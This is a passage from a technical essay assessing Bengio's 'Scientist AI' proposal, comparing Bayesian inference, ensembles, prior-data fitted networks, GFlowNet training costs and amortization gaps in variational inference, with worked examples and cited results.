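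One reply was that Bayesian methods are intractable, that a posterior people could compute with would be much more useful than an ensemble, and that Bengio's task is to make one competitive. The sceptic answered that Bayesian methods are already practical on a small scale. A developer can leave a large network as it is and apply Bayesian inference only to a small classifier that takes the network's internal features as input. The sceptic expected this to capture almost all of the benefit. According to another comment, the researcher Adam Gleave tried something similar at DeepMind in 2021 with one of the company's large language models, and it did no better than ensembling on the tasks he considered. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) also remembered ensembles of about four models beating this approach.

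These are recollections of experiments from 2021, and they concern uncertainty about a classifier's weights. Scientist AI would use the same mathematics differently, to sample explicit theories about the world. Low adoption is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bayesian methods are common where the models are small enough, as in satellite measurement and game ratings. It is stronger evidence for large systems, where explicit graphical models have lost ground to end-to-end training. Even sympathetic researchers have become less enthusiastic. *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, an overview by someone who knows both fields, suggests that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on the subject.

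Ensembles can easily miss improbable theories. If a theory that predicts disaster has a posterior probability of 1%, and each network in an ensemble of four is a sample from the posterior, there is only a 4% chance that any of them will represent it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 networks. The sceptic accepted that ensembles can't resolve probabilities this low but doubted that it matters. Some improbable theories will always predict harm whenever humans don't understand what is going on, so a system that guarded against all of them would never approve anything unfamiliar.

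The sceptic also raised an objection that would hold even if inference took no computation: Bayesian methods don't guarantee good answers on unfamiliar inputs unless the prior and the data have the right properties. Suppose two theories fit every observation so far and differ only in what they predict about an action nobody has tried. Their relative probabilities then depend only on their priors. If the theory that predicts harm is ten bits longer, the prior's penalty on length reduces its probability to about 0.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold will allow the action. More computation wouldn't change that probability. Bengio's proposal therefore needs a reason to expect its prior to favour the right theories, as well as a way to sample them.

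One participant defended the proposal by saying that a Bayesian approach should at least cover the plausible ways of judging harm more systematically than a single model does. This is an advantage when the rival theories have similar priors, but it depends on the sampler finding them all, which again takes a lot of computation.

### The same limits for other networks

A Scientist AI that is too expensive or not accurate enough may never be widely used. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, and warn that developers are more likely to skip a safety method when the tax is high. They think Scientist AI could conceivably fit into the usual way of training language models, but say that finding out will take substantial research. In the introduction to his interview with Bengio, Wiblin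 mentions critics who fear that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and is so expensive to match, that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

However, the hardness theorems apply to any method of answering the question, so they don't show that Bayesian inference would be slower than frontier AI. A language model that reads the host's 300-guest problem in plain English faces the same difficulty as a Bayesian sampler. Under the same assumptions, no feasible amount of training could guarantee that the model's error would be below 0.5 on every such problem. Researchers have proved a related hardness result for diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators.

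An end-to-end network can save effort by avoiding the hard question of which theory is correct. For example, it can predict tomorrow's rain from today's weather without working out which theory of the atmosphere is right. A Scientist AI is supposed to weigh the theories as well, and its safety case depends on how close its probabilities come to the posterior. For the same amount of computation, that extra work could make it less accurate, or it could make it more accurate on unfamiliar questions, where shortcuts learned from past data tend to fail. The theorems don't settle which will happen, because they describe the worst case and both kinds of system will mostly face easier ones. The dispute is about which system gives better approximate answers to the same questions with equal computation.

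## The case that ordinary prediction training is already approximately Bayesian

Bengio and the sceptics both assume that a developer would have to add Bayesian inference to a neural network. A third view is that ordinary training already approximates it well. A network that predicts well across many tasks must have learned how much to conclude from the evidence in each one, and the best possible predictions are the Bayesian ones. If so, a developer would need varied tasks and a large enough network, but not a GFlowNet or an Explainer.

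### Why log loss favours the Bayesian answer

The argument depends on log loss, the score that developers minimize when they train a language model to predict text. If a network gave probability q to the outcome that happened, its loss is −log q. A 90% forecast has a loss of 0.11 nats if it comes true and 2.3 nats if it doesn't.

Imagine a programmer who repeatedly draws a task from a prior, uses it to generate a dataset D and one further case, and trains a network to predict the outcome y of that case from its inputs x and the dataset. Let P be the true posterior predictive for y and Q the network's output. For any given x and D, the outcomes occur with the frequencies in P, so the expected loss is −Σ P(y) log Q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ P(y) log P(y) splits this into two parts, and averaging over all the simulated cases gives

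expected log loss = average entropy of P + average KL(P ‖ Q)

The entropy of P is the expected loss of the exact Bayesian answer. It doesn't depend on the network, so training can't change it. Reducing the log loss therefore reduces the KL divergence and moves the network toward the posterior predictive, even though nobody has calculated it. In the wet lawn example, the correct answer of 0.71 has an expected loss of 0.598 nats and an answer of 0.9 has one of 0.733. The difference of 0.135 is the KL divergence.

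The same thing happens when the network must learn each task from a few examples. Say each task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in four flips, Bayes' rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67, a little below the observed frequency of 0.75. A network trained on millions of simulated coins would also predict 0.67, because that is how often heads comes next among coins that start with three heads in four flips.

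Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) gave this derivation in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* and proved that a network flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive will match it exactly at the minimum of the loss. As with Bengio's objective J, this result identifies the right target but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### Networks trained on invented tables

Müller and colleagues called a network trained this way a prior-data fitted network. Training one only requires samples from the prior, whereas MCMC has to calculate the prior times the likelihood for each theory it visits. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested it first on Gaussian processes, a standard family of models for smooth curves. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact answer when that answer was computable. When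 some of the Gaussian process's settings were unknown and no exact answer was available, the network had a lower log loss than a widely used MCMC method and ran at least 1,000 times faster.

They then tested the network on 20 small real datasets, with only 30 labelled rows available at a time. The average gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.025, compared with 0.066 for XGBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. The network took 13 seconds for all the datasets, while XGBoost took more than 20 hours, most of it for tuning.

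Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, developed the idea into a practical tool called TabPFN. Their program generates about 100 million artificial tables for training. For each table, it draws a random diagram of causes and effects, passes random noise through it, and picks some of the variables as input columns and another as the target to predict. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards. The trained network can predict the missing target values in a real table of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns in a single pass.

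On 29 real classification datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on a scale where the best method for each dataset scores 1 and the worst 0. CatBoost, a tree-based method, scored 0.752 with its default settings and 0.822 after tuning. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods that had four hours for tuning, although only TabPFN had a graphics card.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) raised the limit on table size to a million rows, still with purely synthetic training data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, the standard benchmark, and wins 96% of its comparisons with the best method that isn't a pretrained network of this kind. If TabPFN counts as Bayesian, it is an important exception to the sceptics' point that the leading systems mostly don't use Bayesian methods.

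The approach has done less well when real data differ from the simulated data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. The pretrained networks did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned conventional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, where the network has to make predictions for, for example, a hospital that doesn't appear in the training rows. Prior Labs responded partly by adjusting its simulator to produce more grouped data. TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap, but tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large tables. One would expect a Bayesian predictor with an unsuitable prior to have this trouble with grouped data.

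However, these benchmarks measure accuracy on real tables, and nobody knows the exact posterior for TabPFN's enormous prior. The network also gives only the final prediction. Nagler and Rügamer (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* that it doesn't give the uncertainty in its averages.

### Tests with known answers

Simpler problems allow a direct comparison with the correct posterior. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers to crack codes that replace each of 20 symbols with a unique symbol from the same set. When four replacements remain unused, the correct posterior for the next new symbol gives each a probability of 25%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, too many to memorize. On 2,000 new codes, the network's uncertainty differed from the exact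 value by an average of 0.003 bits.

A second test used a process that moves at random among five hidden states and gives off noisy signals. The error was under 0.0001 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and rose to 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A transformer can evidently do some Bayesian calculations almost perfectly, and slightly beyond the range of its training. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation becomes harder to learn with more dimensions and more possible kinds of task.

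A Scientist AI would also have to decide what kind of rule it is looking at. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested a network on this task using codes on 16 symbols. Half the codes were arbitrary, and half swapped symbols in pairs, so that if A stood for F, F stood for A. The network's implied probability that a code swapped pairs was within 0.004 of the exact value on average.

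The same network failed completely on a rule that multiplies a number by one secret constant and adds another, wrapping around at 17. Its probability for the right kind of rule was off by an average of 0.87, and a network nine times larger did no better. A few lines of code can check whether the rule fits, so the failure wasn't due to intractability. The log loss had the right minimum, but training didn't reach it. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual training schedule that had helped with a simpler arithmetic rule, so a better training method might succeed. But a developer who couldn't calculate the exact posterior might never have noticed the error.

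### Language models as Bayesian predictors

Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability is called in-context learning. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed the first theory of it as implicit Bayesian inference, as Dalal and colleagues recount. If each training document reflects some hidden concept, such as a topic or format, then good prediction requires the model to infer the concept from the text so far. *Everything Is Prediction* writes this as a posterior predictive:

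P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | concept) × P(concept | prompt)

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a consequence of this idea. After three heads in four flips, a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If it samples that flip from its own prediction and then predicts the one after, it gives heads a 5/7 chance following a sampled head and a 4/7 chance following a sampled tail. The average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is again 2/3. Sampled flips contain no new information, so on average they must leave the prediction unchanged, which statisticians call the martingale property.

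Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Most passed when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures became more common with 100. A long continuation is a harsh test, because a model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. The results for draws from a bell curve are more damaging, because every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on a continuation only half as long as the data. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra coin flips than Bayes' rule requires.

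Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that these failures rule out exact Bayesian inference but may worsen predictions only slightly in practice. They measured the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction, as in the derivation above. After 256 coin flips, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. (They mixed in a small uniform probability to avoid extreme values.) On a harder task, predicting the next number from two related ones, the smaller model's divergence was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

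A divergence of 0.020 bits is small for most purposes, but an average can hide errors that matter for a guardrail. If the true probability of harm is 1% and a model reports 0.1%, the divergence is also 0.020 bits. A guardrail with a threshold between those values would allow an action it should have blocked. Low log loss is therefore good evidence that a model's predictions are useful, but much weaker evidence that it estimates rare dangers accurately.

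### What later training does to the probabilities

The derivation covers only the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, and these objectives can have a different minimum. If a grader awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the model scores best by always answering "rain" on a wet morning, and it earns nothing extra for reporting a 71% chance of rain.

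The effect may already be visible in the coin-flip tests. GPT-3 stayed closer to the Bayesian reference than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 stayed closer than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible cause. The evidence for this is weak, because the three models differ in many other ways and Chlon and colleagues got their good results mainly from instruction-tuned models.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips, and that most of the error comes from poor starting assumptions. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models up to 100 flips, one at a time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones were frequently overconfident, moving too far toward 0% or 100%.

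Dalal and colleagues also tried their swapping codes on five commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The best of them, GPT-4o, gave probabilities of a swapping code that were off by 0.18 on average, against 0.004 for the small network trained for the task. The comparison is unfair to the commercial models because the prompt didn't include the fact that half of the codes were swapping codes, so they may have been using a different prior.

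Explicit Bayesian training can bring a model's answers closer to those of Bayesian inference. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights, and Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) replicated the result in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the assistant's recommendation about a third of the time, no better than chance. Fine-tuning on the users' actual choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%.

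The measure favours the model that imitated the assistant. Even so, the gap is a problem for the view that ordinary training is enough, because with unlimited data, training with log loss on the actual choices should also produce the correct probabilities. A likely reason for the gap is that the assistant's recommendations are less noisy than the user's actual choices. In the first round, nobody can know what the user wants, so the actual choice is close to a random label. But the method needs a teacher that can calculate the Bayesian answer. That was feasible here, with at most 625 possible sets of preferences, whereas a Scientist AI would face questions for which no such teacher exists.

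### What internet text is a sample of

The derivation implies that a network will approximate the posterior predictive for whatever process generated its training data. TabPFN therefore learns what is true in the worlds its simulator generates, while a language model, trained on text written by people, learns what people are likely to write.

Suppose 80% of articles about a remedy say it works, and the rest describe careful trials in which it failed. A perfect text predictor will continue a typical article with a favourable claim about 80% of the time. A defender of ordinary training can answer that predicting the trial reports also requires knowledge of whether the remedy works, and that the right prompt might elicit this knowledge. But the output would still be a prediction of what a careful author would write, including any mistakes that careful authors share.

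Bengio and colleagues disagree with the third view here. They label the training text as facts and claims so that the Predictor can estimate whether a statement is true, separately from whether someone would make it. But they disagree less than this suggests, because the inference machine in their 2025 design learns from simulated cases drawn from a world model, which effectively makes it a prior-data fitted network. The log-loss derivation supports that part of the proposal, but the proposal also needs a world model to serve as the simulator. TabPFN's developers could write their simulator by hand because it only had to produce plausible tables, but nobody can write one that covers everything a Scientist AI might be asked.

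## What amortized training costs compared with ordinary training

Without a hand-written simulator, a Scientist AI would have to infer the explanations behind its training text. Bengio still expects training it to take about as much compute as training a current model, because both would use the same architectures and raw data. The architecture determines how many operations the network needs to process one token, but total compute also depends on how many tokens it processes for each passage of source text. That number depends on the training objective.

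The comparison covers the compute needed to obtain the training signal, train on it, and answer queries afterwards. In ordinary language-model training, obtaining the signal takes no extra compute because the next word of the text is the right answer. A Scientist AI has to produce part of its own signal by labelling the text, then proposing and judging hidden explanations for it. Bengio and colleagues specify what these steps must achieve but give no complete algorithm, so nobody can yet calculate how much compute they would take. A rough illustration can still show what the amount depends on.

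### An illustrative multiplier

By a common rule of thumb, a network with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process or generate one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N.

Ordinary training on a passage of T tokens therefore takes about 6NT operations. Suppose that a Scientist AI first writes K possible explanations of the passage, each L tokens long, and then trains on each explanation together with the passage. Writing takes 2NKL operations and training takes 6NK(L + T). Dividing the total by 6NT gives the cost relative to ordinary training:

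multiplier = [2KL + 6K(L + T)] / (6T)

| Explanations per passage (K) | Length of each (L) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a quarter of the passage | 1.3 |
| 1 | same as the passage | 2.3 |
| 4 | a quarter of the passage | 5.3 |
| 4 | same as the passage | 9.3 |

The size of the network cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a small model and a frontier one. At a multiplier of 9.3, a budget that is enough for ordinary training on 10 trillion tokens would be enough for amortized training on only about 1.1 trillion.

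A developer could reduce the multiplier to about 1.8 by using four full-length explanations for only a tenth of the passages and ordinary training for the rest. A labelling model a tenth the size of the Predictor could sort the text, reading and rewriting every token, with about 7% of the compute of ordinary training. The formula leaves out any separate step for scoring the explanations, which would raise the multiplier. It also counts only the compute per passage, and a harder objective may need more passages to reach the same ability.

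Frontier developers already train on sampled reasoning, though, when they use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens to each maths problem. Writing and training on eight responses of the maximum length takes as many operations as ordinary training on about 87,000 tokens of text. A fair comparison would therefore measure the Scientist AI's training compute against a competitor's whole training budget, including reinforcement learning. However, a developer can choose which problems to train on this way, whereas a Scientist AI may need explanations for a large part of its training text.

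The computation needed per query looks less worrying. For a question of 200 tokens, a direct answer takes about 400N operations. Averaging over 100 explanations of 50 tokens each takes about 20,000N more, half for generating them and half for the Predictor to read and evaluate them. The extra computation is 50 times that of a direct answer, but about the same as a current reasoning model uses when it generates 10,000 tokens before answering.

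### How a GFlowNet learns

Counting operations leaves open whether the training works. The main evidence on this comes from GFlowNets, the method that the 2025 design proposed for generating theories. The loss shown earlier for the wet lawn is a special case of one called trajectory balance. The general form is

loss = [log(Z × P_F) − log(score × P_B)]²

Here P_F is the probability that the network takes a particular route, or series of steps, to build an object, and P_B is the share of the object's score assigned to that route. Suppose the network can reach the explanation "both" by adding either the rain or the sprinkler first. If each route gets half of the score of 0.02, the loss is zero when the network takes each with probability 0.01 / 0.28, or about 0.036. Together the two routes give "both" its correct posterior of 0.07. *PowerFlow* (2026) describes P_B as an aid needed only during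 training. A language model writes from left to right, so each text has only one route, P_B is 1, and the term drops out.

The network can learn Z, as in the earlier example, or the software can estimate it from a batch of samples. Suppose an untrained network gives each explanation of the wet lawn a probability of one third:

| Explanation | Score | Network's probability (q) | Score / q |
|---|---|---|---|
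| Rain alone | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Sprinkler alone | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

If the network were correct, every ratio in the last column would be 0.28. Averaging their logarithms gives a provisional Z of about 0.20. The ratio for rain alone is well above this, so training makes that explanation more likely. Training also makes "both" less likely, because its ratio is well below the provisional Z. Training continues until the ratios agree.

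Training the network with trajectory balance on its own current samples pushes it, on average, in the same direction as minimizing KL(Q ‖ P), the usual objective of variational inference. Unlike that objective, trajectory balance also works with samples from other sources, including older versions of the network, as long as every possible object has some chance of being sampled. Reusing old samples saves some of the computation needed to generate new ones.

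### From six billion parameters to 235 billion

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced GFlowNet training for language models in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden variable, and trained the model to write each line of reasoning with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. They scored each one by the probability that the original model gives to the question, reasoning and answer together, which takes one pass to compute. Their loss was a variant of trajectory balance that applies the balance condition to every part of the text as well as to the whole.

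Their largest model had 6 billion parameters. One test was addition and subtraction with a simple calculator, using 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers. On problems with four numbers, the GFlowNet-trained model got 75% right, compared with 20% after ordinary fine-tuning and 14% after PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. On problems with five numbers, more than any in training, it got 41% right, compared with 13% for fine-tuning and 6% for PPO. The advantage was smaller on a second task, judging whether a sentence from a film review expressed an opinion. GFlowNet training beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7 percentage points with 10 labelled examples but was 2 points behind with 50. This suggests that the extra computation helps most when data are scarce.

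Writing samples also takes longer than the operation counts suggest, because a model has to write one token at a time but can train on a whole text at once. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) had some processors write responses continuously while another trained on the stored results. On school maths problems, a model with about a billion parameters trained nearly 50 times faster than with the only rival method of comparable accuracy, on the same number of processors. On a summarization task, the speedup was about fivefold. Much of the gain came from keeping the processors busy, so it doesn't show that the objective needs fewer operations. The method used 20 responses per question to reduce noise in the loss, while similar methods use about four. Relying too heavily on old samples also hurt performance. A summarization model won 82% of its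 comparisons when recent responses made up half of the training mix, but 67% when they made up 40%.

In the most direct comparison of costs, Zhu and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with trajectory balance, PPO and GRPO (another common reinforcement-learning method), using the same batch size and number of steps for each. Across six maths benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with trajectory balance, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model also did best with trajectory balance, averaging 35.6% against about 32% with the other two. At these sizes, training to match a distribution was no less efficient than training to maximize a reward.

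The recipe then failed on larger models. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the small added network that learned Z. This network starts from random settings and has only a few hundred steps to learn, while the language model already works well. Replacing the network's output with random noise barely changed accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model (36.2% with noise, 35.6% without). The size of the gradient, which determines how far the parameters move, exceeded a million in 55 of 421 training steps, but never exceeded 7 with GRPO.

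Liu and colleagues instead estimated Z from each batch, much as in the table above, and limited the influence of extreme samples. This version stably trained a model with 235 billion parameters, on which the original recipe failed to converge. The model's average score on the six maths benchmarks rose from 81.3% to 83.4% after 30 training steps, compared with 82.4% after 100 steps of GRPO. GFlowNet-style training can therefore work at close to frontier scale without using more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning.

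However, all of these models had already learned language and general knowledge through ordinary training, whereas Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. The maths tests also had a program to check each answer, so the training signal took almost no compute to produce. No such program exists for most claims about the world.

The larger tests also changed the target. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both divided the log-probabilities in the loss by the length of the response, to stop long responses from destabilizing training. Suppose the original model gives equal probability to two responses of 1,000 tokens, one right and one wrong. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and the settings Liu and colleagues chose, the right response should be e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the wrong one under the intended target.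 Dividing by length raises this ratio to e⁸⁰⁰⁰. The trained network's preference is much weaker than that, because training stops long before the loss reaches zero. But even a strong preference for right answers does no harm on a maths test, so a high score is no evidence that the network's samples follow the intended posterior.

### Inferring the reasoning behind ordinary text

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) came closer to what a Scientist AI would have to do. It used ordinary web text about mathematics, with no rewards or graded answers. For each chunk of a few sentences, a model inferred the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led the author to write it. The researchers then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on both the text and these inferred thoughts.

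In the first experiment, the larger model GPT-4o-mini generated thoughts for 480 million tokens of text. The small model then trained on 8 billion tokens, about five passes over the combined text and thoughts. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A model trained repeatedly on the original text alone, with the same training budget, solved 5.7%, and one trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh text solved 11.2%. A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the same text, with reasoning added, solved 19.4%, so some of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge. The training budget also excluded the compute used to run GPT-4o-mini.

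A Scientist AI at the frontier would have no stronger model to learn from. In the second experiment, the small model therefore wrote its own thoughts after a short start on GPT-4o-mini's. It sampled four for each chunk, and gave each a weight:

weight = P(thought and chunk) / Q(thought | chunk)

P is the model's probability for the thought and the chunk together, which serves as prior times likelihood, and Q is the model's probability of proposing the thought. The software kept one of the four thoughts at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With more samples, this choice comes closer to a draw from the model's true posterior. A new model then trained on the chosen thoughts and generated better ones for the next round. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and sampling eight thoughts worked better than sampling four.

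In this experiment, the thoughts were about 2.4 times as long as the text, and each model made two passes over the combined material. By the rule of thumb, one round took about seven times as much compute as two ordinary passes over the text alone. Training on the longer material accounts for 3.4 of that, and writing and scoring four thoughts per chunk accounts for the rest. The multiplier would have been higher if the model had trained on all four thoughts instead of one.

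Ruan and colleagues also compared their models with one that trained on raw text for the same number of tokens, and theirs did better. But that comparison doesn't count the computation used to write and score the hidden thoughts, which would have more than doubled the raw-text model's budget, or the earlier rounds that the later models depended on. The result shows that models learn more from a limited amount of text when they train with hidden thoughts. It is less clear that hidden thoughts are also the better use of a fixed amount of computation. Learning more from limited text may matter more if developers run short of good text before computing power, as Ruan and colleagues expect. Their evidence comes from one small model and mostly mathematical text, and the model's scores on simpler word problems fell over successive rounds unless it had extra training on such problems.

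### Equal size is not equal compute

None of these experiments tests whether a network trained from scratch to approximate a posterior becomes as capable as an ordinary network trained with the same amount of computation. To test this, a developer would have to train one network of each kind on the same raw text, with the same total computation. The Scientist AI's total would include labelling the text and writing and scoring the explanations, and the ordinary network's would include reinforcement learning.

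Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero needs to show, with small or fine-tuned models, that its method improves honesty and that "for the same size models" it doesn't reduce capability. That would be useful evidence, but a Scientist AI could pass the test after using nine times as much training computation as the model it matched. The difference would matter a great deal at full scale. Bengio said LawZero can't afford to train an agent of that size, so companies, governments or philanthropists would need to pay for it.

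## How far an amortized answer falls from the true posterior

A network that answers in a single pass saves computation but loses some accuracy. Variational inference offers a way to measure this loss and trace its sources. Part of it comes from the family of distributions the developer chose, and part from the network not producing the best member of that family.

### Splitting the shortfall

Let x be the data, z a possible explanation and Q the approximate posterior. Since P(x, z) = P(x) × P(z | x), the following holds for any z:

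log P(x) = log [P(x, z) / Q(z)] + log [Q(z) / P(z | x)]

The left side doesn't depend on z, so averaging over explanations from Q leaves it unchanged:

log P(x) = Σ Q(z) log [P(x, z) / Q(z)] + KL(Q ‖ P)

The sum is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The log evidence minus the ELBO equals KL(Q ‖ P), and this difference is called the variational gap. KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence. For the best independent Q on the wet lawn, the ELBO is log 0.2, or −1.61, and the log evidence is log 0.28, or −1.27. The gap is the 0.34 nats found earlier.

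Now let Q* be the best member of the family for one particular question, and Q the network's answer:

variational gap = [log P(x) − ELBO(Q*)] + [ELBO(Q*) − ELBO(Q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains because even the best member of the family differs from the true posterior. The second is the amortization gap, which arises because the network doesn't return that best member. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) also separates out an optimization gap, the part that further training of the same network would remove.

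The formula for the amortization gap doesn't include the evidence, so a developer can estimate this gap by optimizing the answer to a single question and measuring how much the ELBO rises. Measuring the approximation gap requires a good estimate of the evidence.

### Two correlated temperatures

Suppose the posterior for last night's temperature at two neighbouring weather stations is a two-dimensional bell curve, with a variance of 1 for each station and a correlation of 0.9. The best approximation that treats the stations as independent has the right means, but gives each station a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It has to be this narrow to avoid pairs of temperatures that are very unlikely under the posterior, such as a warm night at one station and a cold night at the other. The approximation gap is −½ log(0.19), or 0.83 nats.

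The 95% interval for each station is then the mean ± 0.85 degrees instead of ± 1.96, and it contains the true temperature only about 61% of the time. For the sum of the two temperatures, coverage falls to 46%.

If the network also misplaces one mean by 0.2 degrees, the gap grows by 0.2² / (2 × 0.19), or about 0.11 nats. This increase is the amortization gap, and it barely affects coverage, which falls from 61% to 60% for that station. Misplacing both means by 0.2 degrees adds only 0.02 nats if the errors are in the same direction, but 0.40 if they are in opposite directions, because the two temperatures are positively correlated in the posterior. A gap in nats describes the whole distribution and can be a poor guide to the error in any one answer.

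### Gaps in image models

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) introduced this split and measured both parts. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder turns a short hidden code into an image. The encoder performs the amortized inference, taking an image and returning an approximate posterior over the codes that could have produced it.

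The codes had 50 numbers each, and the images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and simplified colour photographs (3-bit CIFAR). To find the best member of the family, Cremer and colleagues optimized the approximate posterior separately for each image. This took so much computation that they did it for only 1,000 images from each of the simpler datasets and 100 photographs. They estimated the evidence with slow sampling methods, which they checked on simulated images. The gaps, in nats per image, were:

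| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | independent | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Digits | flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Clothing | independent | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Clothing | flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| Photographs | independent | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| Photographs | flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

On the photographs, the encoder's failure to find the best answer (the amortization gap) caused far more error than the limits of the family (the approximation gap). The flexible family nearly eliminated the approximation gap there, but the amortization gap grew slightly.

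The approximation gaps may be smaller than they would be in a Scientist AI, because a decoder learns to produce posteriors that its encoder can approximate more easily. For digits, an independent approximation fell 1.43 nats short when the model had trained with the independent family, but the best one fell 24.6 nats short when the model had trained with the flexible family. A Scientist AI's target is fixed, so training can't make it easier to approximate.

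### When a network can match the best answer

Sometimes no network can close the amortization gap, because the input lacks the necessary information. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, studied networks that take one observation at a time and return an approximate posterior for its hidden variable. They proved that such a network can in general match the best independent approximation only in "simple hierarchical models", where each hidden variable produces its own observation and only shared parameters connect these pairs.

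Lawns in different cities fit this pattern if they share only an unknown overall chance of rain. Two lawns that look the same should then get the same answer. In a single garden, however, one day's weather affects the next. Wet grass after a dry week and wet grass in the middle of a storm need different answers, but a network given only today's grass must return the same one. The single garden is a hidden Markov model, and Margossian and Blei showed that for some of these models the gap remains unless the network is given the whole dataset.

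Where a perfect function exists, a small network may be able to learn it. On 10,000 clothing images, a network with two layers of 64 units matched the results of optimizing for each image separately. The amortized method needed two to three times fewer steps, but each step took longer, so the speedup was only about 25%. In another test, some runs failed to converge within 20,000 steps, depending on their random starting point.

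A Scientist AI avoids the missing-information problem in principle, because the correct probability depends only on the query, and the Predictor receives the whole query. It is harder to say whether a network that is practical to train and run can learn to map queries to those probabilities.

Some recent networks cover a much wider range of problems than a single encoder does. The network in *CogFormer* (2026) handles a whole family of statistical models. With the same number of training simulations, its parameter estimation errors were within about 15% of a more specialized baseline's, and its calibration error was minimal. The distributions for individual parameters were very similar to the baseline's, but a statistical test detected differences in how the parameters varied together. More simulations reduced the gap.

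The gap also depends on the network's design. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) examines networks that summarize observations by averaging their features, which loses information about how the features vary together. With ten times as many observations, one part of the amortization gap shrank about sixfold, or about 56-fold when the summary also included products of the features. None of these measurements comes from a network close to the size of a frontier language model.

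### Better families, bigger networks and second attempts

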